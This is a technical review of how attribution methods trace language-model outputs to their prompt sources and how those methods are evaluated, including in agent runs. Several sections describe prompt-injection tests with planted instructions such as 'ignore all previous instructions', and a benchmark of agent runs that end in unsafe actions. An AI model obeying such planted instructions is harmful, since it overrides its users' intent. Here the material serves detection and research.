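The LDS uses only ranks, so it doesn't test whether the scores are the right size, and doubling them all leaves it unchanged. To support a claim that removing a sentence would lower the log-probability by 2, an analyst needs a measure such as infidelity, which Shilpika and colleagues use. Infidelity compares the predicted changes with the actual ones and is zero when they match.

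### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve removes sources one at a time, highest score first, and scores the original answer at each step, so there is no need to choose k. An insertion curve starts with all the sources removed and restores them in the same order. Here are both curves for a four-sentence bridge passage, with invented probabilities and a ranking that puts the date first.

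| Sentences removed or restored | Probability of 1932 when removing | Probability of 1932 when restoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

To compare curves from different prompts, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) rescales them to run between 0 and 1. If f_k is the answer's probability after k of K steps, the rescaled values are

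$$r_k^{\text{del}} = \frac{f_k - f_K}{f_0 - f_K} \qquad\qquad r_k^{\text{ins}} = \frac{f_k - f_0}{f_K - f_0}$$

The area under the rescaled curve summarises the ranking. In the example, it is 0.15 for deletion and 0.82 for insertion. Reversing the ranking, which puts the date last, would swap the two values.

Published areas are hard to compare because papers define and calculate them differently. Walker and Ewetz treat a lower deletion area as better, while *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports a deletion score where higher is better. *Tracing the Evidence* uses the average probability per token (a geometric mean), so that long answers don't all have probabilities near zero. It also ranks tokens by the absolute value of their scores. Deleting a token that counted against the answer can therefore raise the curve, but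 the measure hides this rise by replacing each point with the lowest value so far.

Curves also depend heavily on the exact order of the sources. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions* proposes a method that spreads its scores over many words. The paper attributes the method's weaker insertion results to small amounts of noise, which make words with similar scores swap places in the ranking.

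How well a method does can also depend on the test. Walker and Ewetz's method of passing credit back through earlier sentences beat direct scores in all 40 deletion tests on two question sets, by an average of 11 percent. But when used with Integrated Gradients, it brought little or no gain on their measure of evenly shared credit.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some methods select a piece of text instead of ranking every source. *Noiser* (2025) describes two common tests for such a selection S. Comprehensiveness measures the drop in the answer's probability when S disappears, and sufficiency measures the drop when only S remains:

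$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(R \mid C, Q) - p(R \mid C \setminus S, Q)$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = p(R \mid C, Q) - p(R \mid S, Q)$$

A good selection has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Despite the name, low sufficiency is better because it means the selected text supports the answer by itself. In the four-sentence example, the sentence with the date has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.10.

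The two tests work best together. Suppose a method selects only A from the earlier pair of sentences A and B. If either sentence alone is enough for the answer, both measures are zero, because A supports the answer but the model doesn't need it. If the model needs both sentences, both measures are 0.8, because the answer depends on A but A can't support it alone. Other papers use these tests under different names. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) calls them disruption and recovery, and replaces the embeddings of the missing tokens with zeros.

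Both tests treat all selected tokens alike, so *Noiser* uses soft versions, Soft-NC for comprehensiveness and Soft-NS for sufficiency, which randomly mask parts of each token's embedding according to its score. But a method that gives every token a high score hides more text in the comprehensiveness test and keeps more in the sufficiency test, so it can do better on both without ranking the tokens better. This may partly explain HETA's large lead on Soft-NC. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions* proposes versions that control how much information remains.

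### Random rankings and planted text

Removing almost any text has some effect, so a drop means little without a comparison. The usual comparison is with removing the same number of sources at random. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) ran this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B. On one dataset, removing ContextCite's top three segments lowered the answer's average log-likelihood by 0.80, compared with 0.11 for three random segments. On another, the drops were 0.72 and 0.27, so removing random segments had more than a third as much effect as removing the top three.

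Comparing a method with random rankings shows whether it does better than chance, but not whether it found the right source. To test that, an analyst can plant the source. In the bridge example, the analyst would invent a bridge, so that the model can't know about it from training, and give its opening year in only one sentence of the prompt. If the model answers with that year, but no longer does when the sentence is removed, a good method should rank that sentence first.

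Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test with malicious instructions, such as a command to ignore all previous instructions. Some were written by hand and others were found by an automatic search for effective attacks. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time. This is an easy case, because a successful attack overrides the rest of the prompt, while an ordinary fact is often only one of several sentences that influence the output.

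Planting text also tests only whether a method detects an added influence. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested removed influences as well, though they scored internal features of GPT-2 Small rather than prompt tokens. They either added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence or deleted the only emotional word from another sentence. They then measured how often a feature changed by the edit scored higher than an unchanged one, where chance is 0.5. The result was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions, so the methods detected removed influences barely better than chance.

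The same experiment also shows why agreement between methods is a poor test, since methods that share assumptions can make the same mistakes. SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values), Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. But their correlations with the measured effects of changing a feature were at most 0.28, and close to zero or negative for the direction of the effect.

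### Results for ContextCite and AT2

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite in 2024 on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, TyDi QA (questions about whole Wikipedia articles) and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise). For each sentence of a model's response, they measured the LDS and the top-k drop for k = 1, 3 and 5.

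With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norms, averaged attention and similarity in meaning. Using up to 256 ablations could improve it further. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi, so testing it only on Llama would have made it look like a reliable method that needs little compute.

In April 2025, Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head. They tested it with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of news summaries and questions. They also tested it with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, and traced that model's answers to its chain of thought as well as to the prompt. They used 400 examples from each dataset and measured the top-5 drop and the LDS.

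AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradient norms, and did about as well as ContextCite with many ablations, even on Phi. It worked about equally well whether its training examples came from the task being tested or from a general collection. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, AT2 took less than half as long as one forward pass and less than an eighth as long as one backward pass once trained, even when it had to recompute the attention weights.

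Later comparisons have been less favourable to ContextCite. In the 2025 test on Qwen2.5-7B, the two other methods had larger top-3 drops on both datasets. On the first dataset, their drops were 0.92 and 0.88, compared with 0.80 for ContextCite. On the second, both had drops of 0.99, compared with 0.72 for ContextCite. One of the two was SHAP, and the other was the paper's own method, which uses the results so far to choose which segments to test next.

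*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, from July 2026, compared four methods on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. One of them, TracLLM, searches long contexts using scores similar to leave-one-out. Besides the LDS, the paper used a test based on correct answers to multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. This test measured how much of the context's benefit remained with only the top source, and how much the model lost without that source. The combined score is the geometric mean of the two.

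| Method | LDS, range over three models and three datasets | Combined score, Llama 3 8B | Combined score, Qwen3 8B | Combined score, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.77–0.97 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| AttriBoT | 0.75–0.94 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.64–0.82 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| TokenShapley | 0.11–0.56 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

ContextCite best predicted the effect of random deletions, but TracLLM was best at finding the passage the model needed to answer correctly. The two tests used different datasets, so the questions may explain part of the difference. The Llama scores are also less certain than they look. For three of the methods, the underlying figures are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the context improved the model's results by only about eight questions.

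The top-1 drops are a reason for caution about comparisons like this. On TyDi QA with Llama 3 8B, ContextCite's drop was 64 and AttriBoT's was 39. No method can produce a larger top-1 drop than exact leave-one-out, which AttriBoT approximates, so the gap must come from AttriBoT's shortcuts or from some other difference in how the methods were run. On Qwen3 8B the order was reversed, with 62 for ContextCite and 100 for AttriBoT.

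The same paper also tests the models after fine-tuning them on documents that contained some of the passages. The top-ranked passages changed, and the overlap between the old and new rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM generally fell. The paper counts this as a failure because the passages still support the answers. But if an analyst wants to know what caused the answer, a lower score may be correct, since a model that has learned a fact depends less on reading it. The score alone can't show whether this is why it fell. When the researchers used the scores to separate passages the model had trained on from new ones, no method got more than 52 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

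The paper did not test AT2. In a separate comparison on customer-service conversations, Tang and colleagues found that tracing claims back through earlier turns helped both ContextCite and attention-based scores, but each ContextCite call took 64 forward passes.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested computing the scores on an open model as a shortcut for closed models. The median agreement between two models' scores was 0.451 for sentences but only 0.168 for single words, so scores from a substitute model are weak evidence about individual words. The open models in the ContextCite and AT2 comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

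### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and other measures of importance. They could also often change the weights substantially with little effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found in the same year that attention weights predicted the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predicted it better.

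Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights after training gives only weak evidence about the original model. They also argued that a second set of weights with the same output doesn't prove the first set wrong, because a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

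The AT2 results support part of each position. Attention weights contain enough information to predict the effect of removing text, but an analyst has to learn which heads to use, and a plain average can fail. Even with better averaging, attention weights can't show whether a passage made the answer more or less likely, because they are never negative. *Surrogate Fidelity* found attention uninformative about signed scores.

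### Unfamiliar inputs

Almost all of these tests remove text, and a prompt with missing text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If deleting single tokens turns "The bridge opened in 1932" into "The opened in", the answer may become less likely because the model has lost information or because the sentence no longer makes sense. A method could then score well by picking the words a sentence needs to make sense. Shilpika and colleagues note that, for this reason, many tests replace tokens instead of deleting them, but the replacement can also be unfamiliar to the model.

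The choice of what replaces removed text can reverse a test's result. *ICE* (2026) compares explanations with random ones, and calls an explanation "anti-faithful" if it does worse. When the test deleted text, Llama 3.1 scored 80.8 percent on French. When the test filled the gaps with retrieved text, Llama 3.1 scored 35.1 percent on Hindi and 37.3 percent on Chinese, both anti-faithful. Those figures come from different languages, but GPT-2 was tested both ways on Hindi, and its score rose slightly, from 65.4 percent with deletion to 68.8 percent with retrieved text. The effect of the replacement therefore depends on the model and the language, and no single correction would fix the test.

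### Tests that favour similar methods

Removal tests also favour methods that work by removal. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* points out that the top-1 drop measures almost the same thing as leave-one-out, and that the LDS repeats the random deletions from which ContextCite learns its scores. AT2 has a similar advantage because it also learns from random ablations. A high LDS shows that these methods learned to predict the effects of deletions, which is useful if the analyst cares about deletion, but it is weaker evidence that they found what the model used. Gradient methods are at a disadvantage in these tests because they measure the response to small changes.

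An analyst can reduce this bias by testing with a different kind of edit from the one that produced the scores. For example, if a method identified the date sentence as important by deleting it, changing its date to 1947 should change the answer.

### Training a model for ablation

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) proposes changing the model instead of the test. The researchers work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. Under their definition, an attribution is faithful only if the scores predict the effects of changing the input (agreement) and the model was trained on inputs changed in the same way (validity). Deletion tests on ordinary models can check agreement but lack validity.

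Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model that learns by filling in masked tokens. The standard form of this training masks each token with a probability that varies from 0 to 1, so the training texts range from unmasked to fully masked. The model therefore learns that a mask means "no information at this position", and a partly masked prompt resembles the texts it was trained on.

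This answers the objection for models that had such training. Masks remain unfamiliar to most language models, although Madsen and colleagues note that fine-tuning with masks can help. Random masking also leaves mostly scattered gaps when little of the text is missing, so a prompt that lacks one whole sentence may still be somewhat unusual. Validity also doesn't solve the problem of repeated information.

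### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a limit on what attribution scores can show, even in principle, when the method is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

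The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed by a limited amount. For instance, would raising the feature increase the output or decrease it? The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its actual one, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones whose output is made of straight segments outside that range. Even moderately large neural networks can represent such functions.

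For example, suppose two models each take a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model A's output always equals its input. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls, passing through 1 when the input is 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1. But increasing the input slightly above 1 raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

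Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist. For any behaviour near the input and any score, they can construct a model that has both, because the score also depends on what the model does far away. Suppose a user must decide between two behaviours from the score alone. Let the specificity be the chance of being right when the first is true, and the sensitivity the chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

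$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the score isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and the theorem shows that they don't make it reliable for this task. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can have a small set of desirable properties at once, which is a different claim.

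A method can work well in practice even without a worst-case guarantee, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks, none of them language models, on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They then tested whether attribution scores could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

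### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as plain gradients, leave-one-out and ContextCite, but this doesn't prove that they work. Bilodeau and colleagues do prove that a gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough. They also prove that a user can get a reliable answer by running the model on many changed inputs, provided there is a limit to how fast its output can change. In their example with ten features, detecting sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time takes about 20,000 runs.

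Questions about a prompt are often easier to answer, because a sentence is either present or absent. The proof assumes that each feature can take a range of values, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend only to features with more than a few. Finding out what happens when a sentence is deleted takes only one more run of the model.

But the problem remains if the analyst tries to answer that question from a complete score. Sentence A had the same Shapley value in both versions of the bridge passage, but deleting it changed the answer's probability in only one.

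Nguyen found that Integrated Gradients was not complete on OLMoE-1B-7B, yet its rankings beat random ones for 91 percent of answer tokens under deletion and 78 percent under insertion. A ranking with no information would beat a random one about half the time.

Nguyen points out that the theorem doesn't apply here, since it assumes completeness. Nguyen also asks a different question, whether a ranking usually identifies influential tokens in one model. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a score shows how the output responds to a limited change in one feature, for every model that could have produced it.

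## Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Attribution scores can help explain why a model gave a wrong answer. The analyst finds the first wrong token, chooses an alternative that would have made the answer correct, and scores each part of the prompt by how much it contributed to the model choosing the wrong token over the alternative. For instance, if the model misreads the bridge's opening year, 1932, as 1923, the first wrong token might be "23" and the alternative would be "32". The analyst then changes the text that seems to be at fault and runs the model again.

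In April 2026, Tan and colleagues applied this approach to 926 failures of small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on four benchmarks. They could analyse a failure only if they found a usable pair of tokens, one wrong and one right.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters of the failing model | Average input, in tokens | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent in simulated apps | 4 billion | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
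| EvalPlus | Writing code | 0.6 billion | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 0.6 billion | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| MATH | Solving mathematics problems | 0.6 billion | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |

### Finding the first wrong token

An error usually spreads to the text after it. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a model reasons that the capital of France is Lyon and then answers "Lyon". The token to explain is the first "Lyon", because the second may be a copy of it.

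Four language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each proposed a first wrong token for every failure, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models picked the same token in 56 to 74 percent of cases, and tokens no more than three places apart in 87 to 89 percent. People approved 86 to 97 percent of the proposals that fell within this three-place limit.

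For agents, the first wrong token was the one that committed the agent to actions that could not succeed, such as the start of the wrong tool's name. A tool result could never count as the error, because the agent did not write it. The first wrong token was hardest to identify in code. Tan and colleagues could not identify one for 43 percent of the EvalPlus failures, perhaps because a program can take the wrong approach without any single token being the mistake.

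### Choosing the token that would have been right

Tan and colleagues chose as the alternative the first of the model's ten most likely tokens at that position that would lead to a correct answer. If none did, they tried the ten most likely tokens of a larger Qwen3 model, and if those failed too, they chose a token by hand. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. Rounding in the model's arithmetic can shift the gap by about 0.5, so a smaller gap might be due to rounding.

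Most of the excluded failures dropped out because no alternative led to a correct answer. In 17 percent of the IFEval failures and 12 percent of the GAIA2 failures, the model never stopped writing. In 13 percent of the MATH failures, the gap was too small. A single token could have repaired each of the remaining failures, so they mostly exclude errors that build up over many steps and tasks that the model can't do at all. The approach would therefore probably explain a smaller share of wrong answers in general.

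### Which failures the scores explained

Tan and colleagues attributed the difference between the two logits with AttnLRP, the form of relevance propagation that also gives credit for directing attention. Tokens with positive scores favoured the wrong output, and those with negative scores favoured the alternative. If the scores did not help explain the error, they built a graph of how relevance passed between positions from one layer to the next.

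On all four benchmarks, the most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a token that mattered. One IFEval prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a negative score, since it is a reason not to write one, but it didn't. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same word had a clearly negative score.

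In the other pattern, the model put too much weight on an irrelevant token. This was especially common on EvalPlus and GAIA2. One coding task was to find the even digits between a and b, with an example in which a was 8 and b was 2. The model began its loop with "range(a", which gives an empty range when a is larger than b, whereas "range(min" would have worked. An irrelevant "(a" earlier in the prompt had a high score, so the model may have copied it. That token contributed much less in an 8-billion-parameter model.

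The prompt scores alone explained most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but many MATH failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, and it ranked 0 above the correct 1 as the next digit. Input scores can show which numbers influenced that choice, but not where the calculation went wrong. In another MATH failure, most of the relevance came from the start-of-text marker and very little from the reasoning, which suggests a general preference for the wrong token rather than a misreading of the problem.

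A graph can also show where in the model a failure arises without showing why it happens or how to prevent it. One prompt contained a request, followed by an instruction that began with "First" and told the model to repeat the request before answering. The model repeated the request correctly, but then kept copying and wrote "First" when it should have started its answer with a double angle bracket. Both tokens had strong support from the prompt. According to the graph, support for the bracket jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 in layer 16 and overtook support for "First", but layers 18, 20 and 23 put "First" back ahead.

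These results also depend on how people read the scores. Two annotators independently judged whether the scores explained each failure, and initially agreed on only 71 percent of IFEval cases, 50 percent of MATH cases and 47 percent of EvalPlus cases. After they discussed the definitions, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88 percent. The number of cases is also uncertain, because the shares in the table imply about 145 usable pairs for these three benchmarks, but an appendix lists 57, of which the prompt scores explained 34.

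Tan and colleagues then ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval failures of the smallest one. The larger models corrected most of them, and the instruction's total score changed from non-negative to clearly negative. Where the larger models still failed, the scores looked similar at every size. In a similar analysis of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, the scores changed most early in fine-tuning.

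Both comparisons started from cases that the weakest version got wrong, so some improvement was likely whatever the cause. The scores also divide up the gap between the two logits, so their total tends to become negative whenever a model switches to the right token. The change in the instruction's own score is better evidence that larger models give more weight to instructions.

### Masking suspect tokens and rerunning the model

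The last step is to test the diagnosis. For 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Failures in which the first choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The two forms of relevance propagation found influential tokens faster than gradients did. It is unclear how much better they did than chance, because the comparison doesn't include masking random tokens. A model can also switch from one wrong token to another. Tan and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide which part of a prompt to reword, but they did not test whether rewording led to correct answers.

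An analyst therefore has to rerun the model on the edited prompt and check the whole answer. In the bridge example, the analyst could write the year out in words. If the model samples its answers, the analyst needs to run both versions several times to show that the edit made the difference.

### Passing credit back through written steps

The first wrong token is often in the model's reasoning, several steps before the answer. Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, can trace such an error to the prompt by passing attribution back through the sentences the model generated.

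Consider a constructed prompt with three facts. The station opened in 1929, the bridge opened three years after the station, and the tunnel opened 15 years after the bridge. Asked when the tunnel opened, the model writes:

1. The station opened in 1923.
2. The bridge opened in 1923 + 3 = 1926.
3. The tunnel opened in 1926 + 15 = 1941.

The arithmetic is correct, but the model misread the first year. The right answer is 1947. CAGE links the facts and the written steps in a graph. Suppose the links have the following direct weights, which add up to 1 for each step.

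| Step to explain | Station fact | Bridge fact | Tunnel fact | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | | |
| Step 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Judged by its direct weights, step 3 depends on only one part of the prompt, the tunnel fact, which the model read correctly. Passing the credit back, starting from the top, changes this:

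- Step 1 keeps its direct weights, 0.9 for the station fact and 0.1 for the bridge fact.
- Step 2 gives the station fact 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and the bridge fact 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.
- Step 3 gives the station fact 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.365, the bridge fact 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.235 and the tunnel fact 0.4.

The station fact now has more than a third of the credit for the wrong answer. For longer chains, matrices do the same calculation at once. If D holds the direct weights on the prompt and W holds the weights on earlier steps, the total credit is

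$$C = D + WD + W^2D + \dots = (I - W)^{-1}D$$

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate step, and so on. The series ends because a step can depend only on earlier ones. Walker and Ewetz put all the weights in a single matrix A and write the sum as A(I − A)⁻¹.

Their paper also gives a shorter formula for a single output, but it is easy to misapply. With the original weights, the formula counts routes through only one intermediate step. In this example it would lose a quarter of the credit, nearly all of which belongs to the misread station fact. The matrix version avoids this problem.

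In deletion tests on mathematics problems, CAGE again beat direct scores every time. It reduced the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, by 16 percent on average and by up to 37 percent. For Llama 3 8B, the area fell from 0.285 to 0.221 when the weights came from replacing sentences, but only from 0.429 to 0.412 with Integrated Gradients. The relevant sentences in these prompts were fairly easy to find because the irrelevant ones all read "Unrelated sentence."

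CAGE discards negative scores, which Tan and colleagues used to recognise neglected instructions, so it can show where a wrong answer came from but not which sentence should have prevented it. A high share of credit doesn't prove a fault either, since the bridge fact received 0.235 although the model used it correctly. The analyst still has to read the steps and find the first false one. The graph also shows only how the written text builds on itself, not whether that text is faithful to the model's internal reasoning.

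### Sources in agent runs

An agent is a model that does a task by calling tools, such as a search function or a booking system. By the time it acts, its input may contain a policy, several user messages, tool results and its own earlier turns, any of which can cause a mistake.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how well attribution methods find such sources. The benchmark contains 1,351 agent runs. Each run ends in a normal step towards the user's goal, an unsafe action or a refusal, and has a label for the one component mainly responsible for that ending. Some of the unsafe runs also have labels for the steps where an attack spread and the steps where the agent carried it out.

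Chen and colleagues tested two simple methods, leave-one-out and incremental scoring. Incremental scoring adds the components in order and records how much each one raises the log-probability of the action. Leave-one-out ranked the responsible component first in 53.7 percent of runs, compared with 36.9 percent for incremental scoring. Both did worse when other steps came between the source and the action.

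| Behaviour | Position of the source | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step towards the user's goal | Just before the action | 100% | 100% |
| | Further back | 12% | 47% |
| Unsafe action | Just before the action | 85% | 41% |
| | Further back | 37% | 30% |
| Refusal | Just before the refusal | 95% | 18% |
| | Further back | 45% | 13% |

The two perfect scores mean little because those runs typically had only two candidates, the system prompt and the user's request. The 12 percent is more informative. Later steps often repeat the user's request, so deleting the original may change little. Incremental scoring probably does better there because it credits the request when it first appears.

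Leave-one-out also found the later steps of an attack more often than the earlier ones. The three components it ranked highest included 64 to 90 percent of the steps that carried out an unsafe action, depending on the source of the runs, but only 21 to 29 percent of the steps that spread the attack. The method is most likely to miss the steps an investigator needs to find out how an attack got in.

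Tokengeist, Tang and colleagues' method for tracing a claim back turn by turn, can help with distant sources. When it reaches a tool result, it follows a fixed link to the agent's request for that result and traces where the details of the request came from. On claims that depended on a chain of turns, it scored up to 70 percent for recovering the correct links, compared with under 35 percent for attribution in one pass. On claims with several sources, it averaged 52 percent, compared with 23 percent.

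### Asking about one part of an action

An action can have several explanations. If an airline agent cancels a reservation, for example, the airline's policy explains why the agent was allowed to cancel, while the reservation number came from the customer. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) therefore have the analyst ask a specific question, such as which policy governed the action or where a value came from.

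Their method, from September 2026, uses a small open model as a proxy for the agent's own model, so it works even if that model is closed. It turns the question into a contrast. To find the source of the reservation number, for example, it compares the actual cancellation with an alternative that does not commit to that number. The proxy sees the two as options A and B, once in each order. The target J is the average difference between their logits, and each part h of the run receives the score

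$$\sigma(h) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i \in h} \left\lVert \frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_1 e^{R_i/\tau}$$

Here n is the number of tokens in h, and the derivative measures how sensitive J is to the embedding of token i. R_i is the similarity between that embedding and the average embedding of the question's main words, and τ controls how much the similarity counts. Dividing by the square root of n limits the advantage of long messages. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 64 forward passes for ContextCite in the same tests.

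The quality of the ranking depends on the proxy. With IBM's Granite 3.3-2B, the method ranked the right source first for 57 percent of questions, compared with 38 percent for ContextCite and 32 percent for leave-one-out on the same model. With Qwen3.5-2B, it did so for only 38 percent, worse than both. ContextCite and leave-one-out had less information because they did not receive the question.

The full system combines three proxies. If all three rank the same source first, it accepts that source. Otherwise, a 4-billion-parameter model chooses among the top three candidates of each proxy. On 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1, the system found the right source 64.5 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the frontier models that Liu and colleagues tested, found it 60.4 percent of the time when it read the whole run and answered directly. The small models took 7.4 seconds per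 question, compared with 10.5 for the fastest frontier model. Results varied widely between types of question.

| Question | Three small proxies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did an earlier failure enter? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |

When the proxies failed to find where a value came from, they usually picked a later mention of it. In one run, a ZIP code first appeared in a tool result at step 12, but the system picked step 17, where the agent used it again. The score does not favour the first appearance. For values that appear word for word, an analyst can search the run for the earliest mention.

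The overall lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is therefore small and depends on the mix of questions. GPT-5.6, a newer model than those in the comparison, drafted the reference answers. Human reviewers saw a plausible alternative source for 17.6 percent of the questions, but the system kept its lead when Liu and colleagues removed those questions.

### When another model's scores carry over

A proxy did not have to behave like the agent to find the right sources. Using runs by an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, Liu and colleagues compared how often each proxy would have taken the same action as the agent with how well it ranked the sources. Proxies that matched the agent's actions more often did not consistently rank sources better. Two Granite models matched those actions much less often than Qwen3.5-9B matched its own recorded actions, but they ranked the sources better.

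This is possible because the reference answers describe how information passes through the transcript, which anyone can read. If a reservation number appears in a customer's message and later in a cancellation, any model that reads well enough can connect the two. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that their traces cover this visible history, not what caused the action inside the agent's model.

Tang and colleagues also compared having a model attribute conversations that another model had written with having it rewrite the agent's turns and then attribute its own text. Tracing backwards beat one-pass attribution in both cases, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. But they scored only the claims for which the rewritten conversation preserved the whole reference trail. This leaves out cases in which the new model took its information from somewhere else, where a difference between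 models would matter most.

A proxy's scores can mislead when the agent's model did not use the visible source. Suppose an agent grants a refund within 24 hours of booking, and the policy in its prompt contains that rule. A proxy will probably attribute the answer to the policy. But if the agent's model learned the same rule in training, it might have granted the refund without the policy. The proxy may not have learned the rule, so its scores can't show whether the agent's model needed the policy. A proxy can also miss an odd phrase that influenced the agent's model if the phrase has no effect on the proxy.

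Proxy scores are therefore best for drawing up a shortlist. The analyst can then delete the leading candidate from the agent's input, run the agent's own model several times and count how often it still takes the action. This needs only black-box access, and it tests the model that made the mistake.

### Checking answers, pruning prompts and finding planted text

Attribution scores can also help to catch or correct errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried three such uses of ContextCite.

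The first was to check statements. They had Llama 3 8B answer 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and used ContextCite to find the sentences behind each answer. They then showed the model only the top-ranked text, asked whether the answer followed from it, and used the probability of "yes" to measure how much to trust the answer. This separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than asking the same question with the full context. The check is especially suited to catching misreadings. When the bridge model answers 1923 but the top-ranked sentence gives 1932, the conflict is easy to see. However, a correct answer from the model's memory could fail the check, because the prompt may not contain a sentence that supports it.

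The second use was to prune the context. The model answered once with the full text, then again with only the highest-scoring sentences. This improved the answers on both datasets, probably because the model had less irrelevant text to process. The sentences behind a wrong first answer could lead to the same mistake again, but on average the benefit was larger. Computing the scores took 256 extra model calls per answer, so pruning takes far more computation than answering twice.

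The third was to find planted instructions. The success rate of more than 95 percent is not very precise, because two of the test sets were small. One had 20 handwritten attacks, and the other had the 22 automatically generated attacks that worked out of 1,000 attempts. In either set, one case changes the rate by about 5 percentage points.

The misses show that the scores depend on how much a sentence affects the whole answer. One planted sentence told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player. It changed only a small part of the answer, and ContextCite ranked it second or third. In another case, the planted text was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article about a town. ContextCite ranked a sentence about a man who had set himself on fire above the planted text. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the planted text, so the ranking probably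 explained the refusal correctly, although it missed the attack.

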